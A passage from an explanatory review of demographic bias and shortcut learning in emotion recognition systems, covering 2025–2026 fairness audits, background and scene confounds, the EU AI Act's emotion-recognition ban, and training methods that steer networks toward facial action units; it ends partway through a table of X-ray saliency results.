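Lian and Celiktutan found far larger accuracy gaps by age than by gender or race, the opposite of what Hosseini and colleagues found. This is probably because Lian and Celiktutan had people judge age and looked separately at children under four and people aged 70 or over.

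Of the 56 comparisons, 39 were significant. The test is somewhat too lenient, because the researchers picked the best-recognised group and then tested whether the others did worse. With two groups, this roughly doubles the false-positive rate, from 5% to 10%. They also don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to produce 39 significant results, or gaps of 30 points. Lian and Celiktutan report the same main patterns in all eight networks, so one unlucky training run is also unlikely to explain them.

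They compare their result for anger with Rhue's, but the services Rhue tested overestimated anger in Black faces, while the Swin network recognised anger less often on Black faces than on other faces. A network could make both errors, missing real anger and also seeing anger in calm faces, but recall measures only the first.

The study also shows how unreliable guessed group labels can be. Lian and Celiktutan trained programs on two collections of faces, UTKFace and FairFace, to guess the age, gender and race of people in the test set. The guesses worked fairly well for gender. For age, using the UTKFace program's guesses made the wrong group appear best recognised for five of the seven expressions, and using the FairFace program's guesses did so for three. For race, the numbers were three and two. This casts doubt on the race and age results of Hosseini and colleagues, although Lian and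 Celiktutan did not test DeepFace itself.

They propose a method that does not require group labels for the test pictures. It compares the network's representations of, say, angry test faces with its representations of men and women from a separate, labelled collection. Its measure of association is

A = average of (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

where cosine similarity is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If angry faces have an average similarity of 0.6 to men and 0.2 to women, the associations are 0.8 and 0.6, a difference of 0.2.

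The method identified the same best-recognised groups as the human labels did, and the differences in similarity it measured were within one percentage point of the differences in recall. That match is surprisingly close, because similarity and recall are different kinds of quantity. The method does not show that the network uses gender to recognise anger. If most of the angry test faces are men's, they may resemble other men's faces in the network's internal features even if its final answer ignores gender.

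### Smiles among the negative labels

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined errors that recall does not measure. They applied two accurate models, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet, to FairFace, a dataset of 108,000 faces annotated with apparent race. They sampled 2,650 of the results, aiming for 50 for each combination of race and predicted emotion. They counted how many of the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were actually smiling or neutral.

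| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

In chi-square tests, which check whether counts differ by more than chance would explain, the share of smiles was significantly higher than for white people in every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people. The share of neutral faces was significantly higher than for white people in all six groups, including Middle Eastern people (51.4%).

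Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to assign negative emotions to people who were not white, even when they smiled. The percentages do not establish this, because they give the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, rather than the share of smiling people who received a negative label. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative label to 50 of 1,000 smiling people in each of two groups, one white and one Black. If it also correctly labels 150 frowning white people and 100 frowning Black people as negative, smiling people account for 25% of the white group's negative labels and 33% of the Black group's. These shares are close to the ones in the table, even though the model mislabels smiling people at the same rate in both groups.

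To test the claim, the researchers would need to count how many of all the smiling people received a negative label. The results for neutral faces have the same problem. They also fit poorly with Lian and Celiktutan's finding that the Swin network recognised neutral expressions on Black faces about four percentage points more often than on white ones.

Khan and Stinson also judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB pictures to be posed, although both datasets are supposed to show expressions in the wild. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks did not rise (AU6). For other expressions, they looked for recognisable film actors, plain single-colour backgrounds, or a person facing the camera under bright artificial light. These signs are rough, since someone can feel genuine surprise in front of a plain wall.

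If the judgments are broadly right, exaggerated expressions in these datasets may often appear with plain backgrounds and studio light. A network could then learn to predict a strong emotion from the studio setting. The researchers did not test whether their models had learned this.

### What each cause would look like

A group gap can arise in at least five ways, and each should leave a different pattern.

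| Cause | Expected pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | One group gets a label more readily, with higher recall and more false alarms, especially on faint expressions | Edit the cue, or remove its association with the label and retrain |
| Too few examples | Errors on the rare group spread over many expressions | Add examples of the group without changing its mix of emotions |
| Biased labels | The model agrees with the annotators but not with trained coders | Have coders relabel the test pictures |
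| Lighting or image quality | Dark or blurred pictures cause errors in every group | Compare pictures of similar quality |
| Chance | The gap changes with new test pictures or a retrained model | Use a permutation test and train several times |

The smile classifier that Denton and colleagues tested fits the first row. It missed fewer smiles on people with lipstick but also falsely detected more. If it had been better at recognizing smiles on those faces, both kinds of error should have fallen. But biased labels can produce the same pattern, because a network trained on them learns to apply a label more readily to one group.

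A shortage of examples does not easily explain the results for the youngest children in Lian and Celiktutan's audit. RAF-DB has fewer than 20 pictures of children under four showing fear and fewer than 20 showing anger, and such pictures are probably uncommon in AffectNet too. Yet the Swin network recognised fear and sadness best in this age group, while recognising neutral expressions 13 points less often than in the best group. A network that had learned to associate babies with distress would produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that babies cry with their whole face, which makes their sadness easier to recognise than an adult's. Counting how often the network labels a calm baby as sad would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

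A shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation for people aged 70 or over. They had the largest shortfall in accuracy for four of the seven expressions, and AffectNet probably contains few of them. Wrinkles can also resemble parts of an expression, such as the creases of a frown, so older faces may be harder to read even with plenty of training pictures. Khan and Stinson likewise found that only 4% of their sample from the training datasets had the darkest skin tones, but they did not test whether adding more such faces would reduce the errors.

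Microsoft found that poor-quality images had caused some errors that looked like unfairness in its face service, and acknowledged that such images can be more common in some groups than in others. None of the three 2025 audits compared groups at equal brightness or sharpness.

Of the three, Lian and Celiktutan come closest to ruling out chance, but they changed neither the faces nor the training data, so they can't identify a shortcut. The earlier AffectNet experiment by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues comes closest to distinguishing a shortcut from a shortage of examples. Neither version of the training data included angry women, but the gap in recall was much larger when women appeared with the other emotions.

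### Gaps that depend on the background

Auditors can also mistake one shortcut for another. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four image collections used to measure gender bias in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or match them with text. They first tested how well a classifier could predict a person's gender from the rest of the picture. Depending on the collection, it was right 71% to 81% of the time when given a list of the objects in the picture, and 58% to 66% of the time when given only the background, with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

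They then asked models questions such as whether the person could become a teacher, and measured the difference in "yes" answers between pictures of men and women. After a small change to the pictures, they measured it again and calculated

Δ = 100 × |original gap − new gap| / |original gap|

If blurring the background changes a gap from 0.02 to 0.05, Δ is 150%. For the model LLaVA-OneVision, covering 10% of the objects changed the gap by about 20% on average. On one collection, slightly blurring the background changed it by 166%. Changing the brightness, which was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually had little effect.

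The largest percentages can be misleading because they are relative to gaps that may be very small. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps below 0.005, but a gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.026 still counts as a 160% change. The effect on rankings is easier to interpret. On one collection, covering objects moved the model Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased, so someone choosing a model by its bias score could pick a different one after a change unrelated to gender.

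These were pictures of whole scenes, and cropped faces contain far fewer objects. But an expression audit could go wrong in the same way if, for example, more of the women's pictures were studio portraits with plain backgrounds and clear smiles. Recall for happiness would then be higher for women even if the network did not use gender. Auditors could check for this by replacing everything outside the face with grey in all the pictures and measuring the gap again. The grey can affect the network too, as it did with LIME's grey patches, so a second test with a different background would be useful.

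Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing Δ alongside each bias score. They doubt that anyone can build a dataset free of such associations, because most background properties are unlabeled and image generators add their own biases.

### The European ban

The European Union has restricted some of the uses that worried Rhue, such as software that analyses job applicants' faces. Article 5 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

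The Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning, question the scientific basis of these systems. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express the same emotion the same way. The recitals list limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. They also warn of discrimination, especially where an employer or school has power over the person being analysed.

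Removing a shortcut would address only some of these objections. A network that did not rely on hair, skin or background could recognise a smile equally well on everyone and still be wrong about whether the person was happy. The ban therefore makes no exception for accurate or well-audited systems.

The ban exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines, so an employer can't use it to monitor staff for general stress or burnout. The guidelines also count recruitment as part of the workplace. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that scores personality, like Retorio's.

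Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, with duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The high-risk uses include scanning crowds for angry faces, the other use that concerned Rhue. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education in place.

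Companies can still sell general-purpose emotion recognition and leave customers to follow the rules. *Emotion*, part of the AWS developer documentation, lists labels such as happy, angry and confused. It warns that these labels do not establish what a person feels, and forbids any use that would violate the Act.

The Act also distinguishes expressions from emotions. Software that only detects a smile or a frown does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer a feeling. Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that monitors professional drivers for tiredness. It also would not cover the hospital pain monitor that Weitz and colleagues envisaged, even if that monitor made more mistakes on patients with facial palsy.

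## Emotion recognition from whole scenes, where context is meant to count

The Act's distinction between expressions and emotions also affects what counts as a shortcut. A program meant only to detect smiles has no good reason to use the background, but one meant to name emotions may, because people use the background too. Most of us would interpret a tense face differently at a graveside than at a football match, and we would usually be right to do so.

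### Winners who look like losers

Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012), in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, tested how much people can tell from a face when the emotion is extreme, using photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. One group of 15 people saw only the faces, another only the bodies, and a third saw both, according to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013). The people who saw bodies, with or without faces, could tell the winners from the losers. Those who saw only faces did no better than chance and rated winners and losers as equally negative.

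The researchers then put winning faces on losing bodies and losing faces on winning bodies. People mostly judged these pictures by the body. They were not aware of how much the body mattered. Of those who had seen complete pictures, 53% said they had relied on the face. In a separate group that only heard the pictures described, 80% expected to rely on the face alone.

Posed faces are open to the same influence. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes an earlier experiment in which Aviezer and other colleagues put posed disgusted faces on various bodies. People called the disgusted face angry 80% of the time when it was on an angry body. When it was on the body of a bodybuilder showing off his muscles, nobody classed it as negative.

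The tennis players' faces did contain some information about who had won. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained coders recorded four action units on the same 176 faces without seeing the bodies. Winners smiled more often than losers (27% against 10%) and more often had their mouths stretched open (53% against 32%). A formula using only these two movements classified 65.3% of the pictures correctly, though it would probably do slightly worse on pictures it had not been fitted to. The researchers also told 25 people, correctly, that more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners, and told another 25 the opposite. Neither hint changed the ratings.

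A network could therefore learn to tell winners from losers by the face better than people do, provided its labels recorded who had won. If the labels were based on people's impressions, it would learn to predict those impressions instead. When annotators see the whole photograph and the network gets only the face, the labels depend on information the crop removed. Any shoulder or raised arm left at the edge of the crop then helps predict the label, and training will reward the network for using it.

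The people in these photographs are at the peak of an emotion, so the results do not show that faces are equally ambiguous in everyday situations.

### How closely faces follow feelings

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), and how rarely they make that face when they don't feel it (specificity).

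On reliability, they cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face during an average of 19% of emotional events. The strength of the expression correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, which psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

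Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion. The smile with raised cheeks is one striking failure, since people can produce it on purpose when they are not happy, and it often occurs when they are signalling submission or friendliness.

An invented example shows why both properties matter and why the setting helps. Suppose people scowl during 19% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments.

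| | Angry moments | Scowls when angry | Other moments | Scowls when not angry | Share of scowls that mean anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 19 | 900 | 45 | 30% |
| Quarrel | 500 | 95 | 500 | 25 | 79% |

A scowl is much more likely to indicate anger during a quarrel than elsewhere, because anger is more common there. An observer who ignored the quarrel would lose useful information. Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that what a facial movement means can itself vary with the situation.

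Defenders of basic emotion theory hold that people everywhere share a small set of emotions, each with its own causes, bodily changes and expression. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* traces this view to Darwin, who thought emotional expressions were innate. Some of the evidence that Barrett and colleagues discuss supports this view. For most of the emotions studied, people made the expected face more often than chance. People from different countries also pose anger, fear and surprise in similar ways. In one early study, American students watched nine people from the Fore culture of Papua New Guinea pose emotions, and chose one of six words for each. They recognised happiness 73% of the time and sadness 68%, far above the 17% expected from guessing, but fear only 18%. Barrett and colleagues reply that a pose shows what people believe an expression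 looks like, and that spontaneous faces often look quite different.

In a commentary on the review, Tracy and other emotion researchers argue that expressions can be meaningful without matching six emotions one to one. They propose measuring head and body movements and changes in the voice as well as the face, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett and colleagues also deny that facial movements are meaningless. The two sides still disagree about what emotions are, but neither position gives engineers much reason to expect a cropped face alone to reveal a feeling.

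### Networks with a separate view of the scene

Several datasets exist for training systems on whole scenes. The best known is EMOTIC, which *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes as having 23,571 pictures of 34,320 people. Annotators marked each person with one or more of 26 categories, including engagement, sympathy and embarrassment, based on what they thought the person was feeling. CAER-S contains about 70,000 stills from 79 television shows, each with one of seven labels.

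The basic network for EMOTIC has two branches, one for the person's body and one for the whole picture, and combines their outputs. Because the whole picture includes the person, the second branch could learn to look at the face and add nothing new. CAER-Net, introduced with the CAER data, gives one branch the face and the other the picture with the face hidden, so the second branch has to predict the label from something else, such as a gesture, another person or the furniture.

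*Context_Driven Emotion Recognition* (2025), in the journal *Information*, describes a network with three branches. One receives the main person's face (assumed to be the largest in the picture), another receives that person's body on a black background, and the third receives the scene with the person blacked out. The network reached 56.42% accuracy on NCAER-S, a revised version of CAER-S with seven emotions. That was about eight percentage points higher than an earlier network, GLAMORNet.

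The comparison may not be fair. NCAER-S was made because CAER-S had stills from the same videos in its training and test sets, so a network could score well by recognising a room or a costume. The 2025 study found too few test pictures for some emotions, so it merged the training and test sets and divided them again. It doesn't mention keeping stills from the same video in the same set, so the same rooms and costumes may again appear in both.

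The third branch also receives more than scenery. Its software blacks out the exact shape of the person, so the outline can still show whether someone is slumped or has both arms raised. Other people also remain visible, and the study's attention maps often highlight their faces and bodies. In one example, the main person and a bystander are both happy. Using bystanders as cues could be sensible, since people in company often share a mood, but it fails when one person is laughing at another.

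The network recognised 85% of the fearful pictures and 75% of the disgusted ones but only 35% of the happy ones, which is unusual because happiness is often among the easiest expressions to recognise from a face. The study attributes this to an imbalance in the training data. Another possibility to check is that the fearful pictures come from a few dark, easily recognised programmes.

### Which objects go with which emotions

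In *EmoCAM*, Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (2024) developed a way to find which objects a scene-based network relies on across a whole collection of pictures. They applied it to EmoNet, a convolutional network whose last layer other researchers had trained on 137,482 pictures. EmoNet's labels describe the emotion a picture evokes in the viewer, not the emotion of anyone in it. Its categories include craving and aesthetic appreciation as well as joy and surprise.

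The test pictures came from FindingEmo, a set of 25,869 photographs that each show several people in a natural setting. For each photograph, the procedure was as follows:

1. An object detector drew boxes around everything it recognised, from a list of 601 classes such as "human face", "tree" and "car".
2. Grad-CAM made a map of the regions that supported EmoNet's answer.
3. The software averaged the map's values inside each box and kept the boxes with an average above 0.3.

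The researchers then took all the photographs that EmoNet had given a particular label and calculated the share that had at least one important box of each class. If EmoNet labelled 200 photographs "excitement" and 30 of them had an important box for sports equipment, the score for that label and class would be 15%.

Human features were the most important overall, and apart from clothing, the face ranked highest for every emotion. Sports equipment was associated with excitement and food with craving, which makes sense. Furniture was associated with interest and plants with surprise, but the researchers suspect these links are coincidences in the data. Four other attribution methods, including LIME and LRP, gave very similar rankings. Two of the methods also linked pillows to sexual desire.

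The scores partly reflect how common each object is, so they may overstate the focus on faces that Doulfoukar and colleagues find encouraging. Suppose faces appear in all the photographs and pass the threshold in half of them, while balls appear in 4% and always pass. Faces would score 50% and balls 4%, even though EmoNet relied on every ball. Dividing by the number of photographs that contain the object would correct this. How common objects are might also explain some of the agreement between the five methods, since all of them used the same boxes and a common object will tend to score highly with any method. The averaging also favours small boxes. In one picture, an ear ranked as the most important object only because its box was tiny.

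Besides using maps, the researchers pasted a rugby ball in several places onto a photograph that EmoNet had labelled "joy".

| Position of the ball | Joy | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Over one person's head | 30.2% | 66.1% |
| Just left of that person's face | 34.2% | 62.1% |
| Just right of that person's face | 43.9% | 42.1% |
| Over the other person's head | 52.0% | 30.7% |

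Covering a face removes evidence of joy, so the second row alone would not prove much. The third row is more convincing because the ball sits beside the face and has nearly the same effect.

They then pasted a rugby ball, a football or a lotus flower into every photograph in the collection, at 17 positions in turn. The flower was a control, because it also covers part of the picture but has nothing to do with sport. It changed far fewer labels than the balls did. "Excitement" was the most common new label at 4 positions for the rugby ball, 7 for the football and none for the flower. The kind of object clearly matters, although even with the balls, the most common new label at most positions was something other than "excitement".

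Whether any of this is a shortcut depends on what EmoNet is used for. Sports pictures excite many viewers, so a ball is reasonable evidence about the emotion a picture evokes. It is much weaker evidence about how the people in the picture feel, because half of them may be losing. If a developer used EmoNet to judge the players' emotions, the same cue would become misleading even though the network hadn't changed.

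### When the beach always means happy

A model designed to use context can still rely too heavily on the scene. In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) give the example of a model learning that hospitals mean sadness and playgrounds mean happiness. The model may then apply this rule to people it does not fit. If every beach in the training data has happy people on it, the model can label them correctly from the beach alone, and may miss that a person on a new beach is crying.

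Yang and colleagues measured how common such one-sided scenes are. They had a network name the type of place in each picture, then calculated for each type how mixed the labels were, using entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of pictures of that place that have the emotion. If half the pictures from parks are happy, H is 1. If all or none are, H is 0, and the place alone settles the label. In EMOTIC, about 45% of the types of place they examined had zero entropy for happiness and about 40% for anger. Party scenes, for example, were almost always happy.

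Some of those zeros may be due to chance. If half of all pictures are happy, a place with only three pictures will have zero entropy a quarter of the time. But chance probably doesn't explain the result for parties, and Yang and colleagues give two plausible causes. People take more photographs of happy people in pleasant places, and annotators may assume that someone surrounded by greenery feels good. The second cause is another annotation bias, based on greenery instead of gender.

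Their remedy starts from the do-operator, which the Jena researchers also used. An ordinary model gives the probability of an emotion Y for a picture X as

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

where z is the type of scene. For a picture of a beach, P(z | X) is 1 for "beach" and 0 for everything else. The adjusted version gives every picture the same mixture of scenes:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

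Suppose 40% of the training pictures show beaches and 60% show hospitals, and the model gives these probabilities of happiness.

| Person | At a beach | In a hospital | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Crying | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The adjustment makes the model much less likely to label the crying person on the beach as happy. It also gives the person who is hard to read the same score in both places, so the model loses any valid evidence the beach provided. In this pure form, the formula removes useful context along with misleading context.

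The module Yang and colleagues built is milder. They blacked out the labelled person in every training picture, described the rest with a network trained to recognise places, and sorted the descriptions into groups (256 for EMOTIC). The average of each group served as a typical scene. For each new picture, the module adds a weighted mixture of these typical scenes to the original network's features, which still include the picture's own background. The weights also depend partly on the picture, whereas in the formula they are the same for all pictures.

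The module improved all four networks tested on EMOTIC. Performance was measured by mean average precision, averaged over the 26 emotion categories, which is high when the pictures labelled with an emotion come near the top of the model's ranking for it. The basic two-branch network rose from 27.93% to 30.88%, and the best of the four from 35.28% to 39.13%. When random numbers replaced the typical scenes, both networks did slightly worse than without the module, so the gain does not come simply from a larger network.

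The gains were uneven. For the basic network, accuracy on "anticipation" rose from 57% to 94%, which accounted for nearly half of the total improvement, while surprise fell from 22% to 13% and fear from 16% to 9%. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures and presumably share its happy parties and beaches. Geirhos and colleagues' theory implies that a model that stops relying on a shortcut should normally lose accuracy on such a test. The higher score shows that the module improved predictions on EMOTIC, but showing that it removed the bias would require a test set of unhappy people in pleasant places. Yang and colleagues give individual examples of corrected mistakes, including a neutral person at a hospital entrance whom the original network had labelled sad.

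*Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) criticises the fixed set of typical scenes. It instead estimates what the context alone would predict and removes that from the final answer. Abbas and colleagues added simplified versions of both methods to a network that uses CLIP to describe the scene, and neither helped. The plain network scored 34.52%, and the one with a simplified version of Yang's module scored 34.04%. The difference is small, and they stress that they did not reproduce the original methods exactly. Still, a developer can't assume that adding such a module to a newer network will improve it.

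### Vision-language models and mixed signals

General vision-language models can name the emotion in a photograph without special training, and they were trained on far more scenes than any emotion dataset contains. The obvious way to test how much they rely on the scene is Aviezer's, which puts a happy face in a sad scene and a sad face in a happy one. Most recent studies use similar tests, but not this exact one.

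She, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AICA-Bench*, hid the faces in 500 pictures from EMOTIC and a similar collection, keeping only pictures in which a person could still infer the emotion from the rest. F1 fell by 11.1%, and they concluded that the models rely too heavily on the face, which they call a visual shortcut. The usual complaint about FER is the opposite, that models rely too heavily on cues outside the face. The drop alone does not show that the models use a shortcut, because any system that combined face and scene sensibly would do worse after losing one of them. Covering an equally large part of the background, and giving people the same masked pictures, would show whether the loss is excessive. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer the newest.

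Research on dogs suggests the opposite. Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues found in *Investigating the Capabilities of Large Vision Language Models in Dog Emotion Recognition* that GPT-4o and Gemini often relied on the background. The models did hardly better than chance on cropped faces with little scenery. The same model could produce both results if it uses whichever cue it can interpret. It may interpret human faces more easily because the web has many captioned photographs of people smiling, but few reliable descriptions of what a dog's ears mean.

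An experiment on printed text comes closest to the right design. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, made 781 pictures in which a sign or label differed from what the scene would suggest, and asked 15 models to transcribe it. Even when the text was clear, the models gave the expected word instead of the printed one in 8% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the surroundings reduced these errors, and blurring the text increased them. If models treat faces the same way, the scene will matter most when the expression is faint, as hair did in the invented example of the scowl. To run a similar test on faces, researchers would first have to decide the right answer for cases such as a smiling person at a funeral, whereas with text the right answer is plainly the printed word.

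Telling a model how much weight the face deserves can help it balance face and context. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged emotions from both the face and the situation. When the prompt took account of how expressive the face was, the correlation between the model's answers and the reference ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for how pleasant the emotion was, and from 0.60 to 0.66 for basic emotions. This adjustment gives expressive faces more weight than blank ones, which is roughly consistent with the scowl arithmetic. But even very expressive faces can mislead people, as the tennis players' faces did.

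Other benchmarks test conflicts between the face and the voice. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) includes videos in which someone looks sad but speaks in a calm tone. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026) argues that such tests do not address why the signals disagree. A person may be hiding a feeling, in which case the calmer signal is the deliberate one. Similarly, a waiter may smile during an argument with a customer, and neither averaging the cues nor picking the stronger one will explain the smile.

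### Deciding whether the background is a shortcut

Whether the background counts as evidence depends first on what the system claims to measure. Take a photograph of someone on a beach.

| What the system claims to name | Is the beach evidence? |
|---|---|
| The facial expression | No, a smile is the same movement anywhere |
| How the person appears to people who see the whole picture | Yes, because it influences those people |
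| What the person feels | Only as far as people on beaches really do feel happier |
| How the picture makes viewers feel | Yes, viewers are reacting to the beach too |

Systems trained on EMOTIC belong in the second row. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) calls their task "apparent emotion recognition", since they predict annotators' labels and nobody has checked what the people in the pictures felt. If a company sells such a system as a detector of feelings, the system belongs in the third row, where the annotators' belief that greenery makes people happy counts as an error.

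The cue must also stay informative where the system will be used. In the scowl example, the quarrel was useful only because anger was more common in quarrels. Suppose a network has learned from web photographs that hospital rooms go with suffering, and a hospital installs it on a ward. Every patient has the same background, so the room can't help distinguish those who are suffering from those who are not. It can only raise everyone's score for suffering. A patient's posture might still be informative, because it can change when the patient is in pain.

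Developers can test for this before installing a system by counting errors separately for people whose expressions fit the scene and those whose expressions don't, such as a child crying at a birthday party or a patient laughing with visitors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the second group, because most photographs of birthday parties show happy children.

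## Training methods that push models back to the face

Developers of a system that only has to name the expression will want it to ignore hair and background. They can rebalance the training photographs or, as Chen and Joo did, train the network to treat faces with the same action units alike. (Networks for whole scenes need a different correction, such as the module by Yang and colleagues or the one that Devi, Bohi and Kumar (2025) propose in *AGCD-Net*.) Other methods try more directly to make the network rely on the face. Most of them raise accuracy by a few percentage points, but it is much less clear whether they remove shortcuts, because few researchers have tested for that.

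### Matching the map to the action units

In *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024) trained networks to produce maps that highlight the areas a human coder would check. They started from a list of the action units that usually go with each expression. For happiness, these are raised cheeks, raised lip corners and parted lips. Software then found 68 landmarks on the face in each training picture and marked the areas for the labelled expression on a target map, so people only had to label the expression.

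The network's own map, T, is the average of all the feature grids in one layer, and the last layer worked best. Training then minimises

loss = −log p + λ(1 − cos(T, A))

where p is the probability of the labelled expression, cos is the cosine similarity of the two maps, and λ sets how much the map matters. Suppose a map has only four cells and the label is happiness.

| | Eyes | Cheeks | Mouth | Hair | Similarity | Penalty at λ = 4 |
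|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target map | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Network before training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 2.85 |
| Network after training | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

Belharbi and colleagues tested this method on eleven kinds of classifier. On RAF-DB, the similarity between the network's map and the target rose from 0.38–0.63 to 0.80–0.88. Accuracy rose by up to 1.3 percentage points on RAF-DB and by 0.6 to 3.4 points on AffectNet.

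The most striking case is APViT, a transformer whose similarity score on RAF-DB rose from 0.38 to 0.85 while its accuracy went from 91.00% to 91.03%, or one more correct picture out of 3,068. Belharbi and colleagues conclude that the network found different features that work equally well. It may instead be making nearly the same decisions as before while producing a different map. Counting how many individual answers changed would help distinguish the two explanations.

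The scores also depend on the size of the target, as Rieger's μ did on the size of the box. If the target marks 30% of the picture evenly, a map that weights the whole picture equally scores √0.3, or about 0.55, which is close to what the ordinary networks achieved. The target also includes every action unit on the list, whether or not the person shows it, so a surprised person with a closed mouth still gets a target over the jaw. The final score compares the map with the same kind of target it was trained to match. Belharbi and colleagues did not test their networks on a new dataset or on edited faces, and they did not check for gaps between groups.

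### How a hair cue can end up on the mouth

Each cell in a network's last grid lies over one part of the picture, but its value depends on a much larger area. With filters three pixels wide, a cell covers three pixels of the original picture in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third. Whenever the network halves its grid, each later layer adds twice as many pixels. In the last layer of a deep network such as ResNet-50, a cell over the mouth can draw on the entire photograph. In a transformer, patches exchange information from the first layer.

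Suppose the mouth cell's value is 2 × smile + 1 × long hair, and every other cell is zero. The map then lies entirely on the mouth and looks right, but cutting the person's hair lowers the score. Belharbi's penalty doesn't prevent this because its target depends on the label. A network that identifies happy faces by their hair can reduce the penalty by responding strongly at the mouth whenever it finds long hair.

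A network can also pick up gender from the face itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes gender in CelebA as a cue made up of many simpler features, which individually need not be tied to one gender. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) notes that hair, cosmetics, skin texture, facial hair and gender presentation often occur together in face photographs. If women are more often labelled happy and men angry, a network restricted to the brows, cheeks and mouth could still learn that pattern.

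Experiments with known shortcuts confirm that a network's maps can fail to match its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues for the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a colour tint over the whole picture. They then compared two training methods that used an outline of the clothing. One penalised maps that highlighted areas outside the outline, and the other also trained the network on pictures showing only the clothing.

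The penalties raised the share of the map's weight inside the outline (the same kind of measure as Rieger's μ) by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the planted cue no longer predicted the label, these networks were at most 1.6 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Training on the clothing alone improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it changed the maps less. It worked best against the square and the strongest background cues, and helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. Uneven lighting or a camera's colour cast would cause the same problem in photographs of faces.

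In one test, Dembinsky and colleagues used all their methods together to counter a square that matched the clothing 95% of the time. The network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, and its maps shifted to the clothing too. But the maps became worse at predicting how altering the highlighted pixels would change the network's answer. The researchers conclude that the maps had shifted toward the clothing more than the network's behaviour had.

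*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) had reported something similar in X-rays. In one task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital. In the other, 90% of the training X-rays with pneumonia were taken from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns. The table gives each network's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. It also gives the overlap between the network's saliency map and the region marked as relevant.

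| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Same features for full and scrambled pictures | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Map penalised outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

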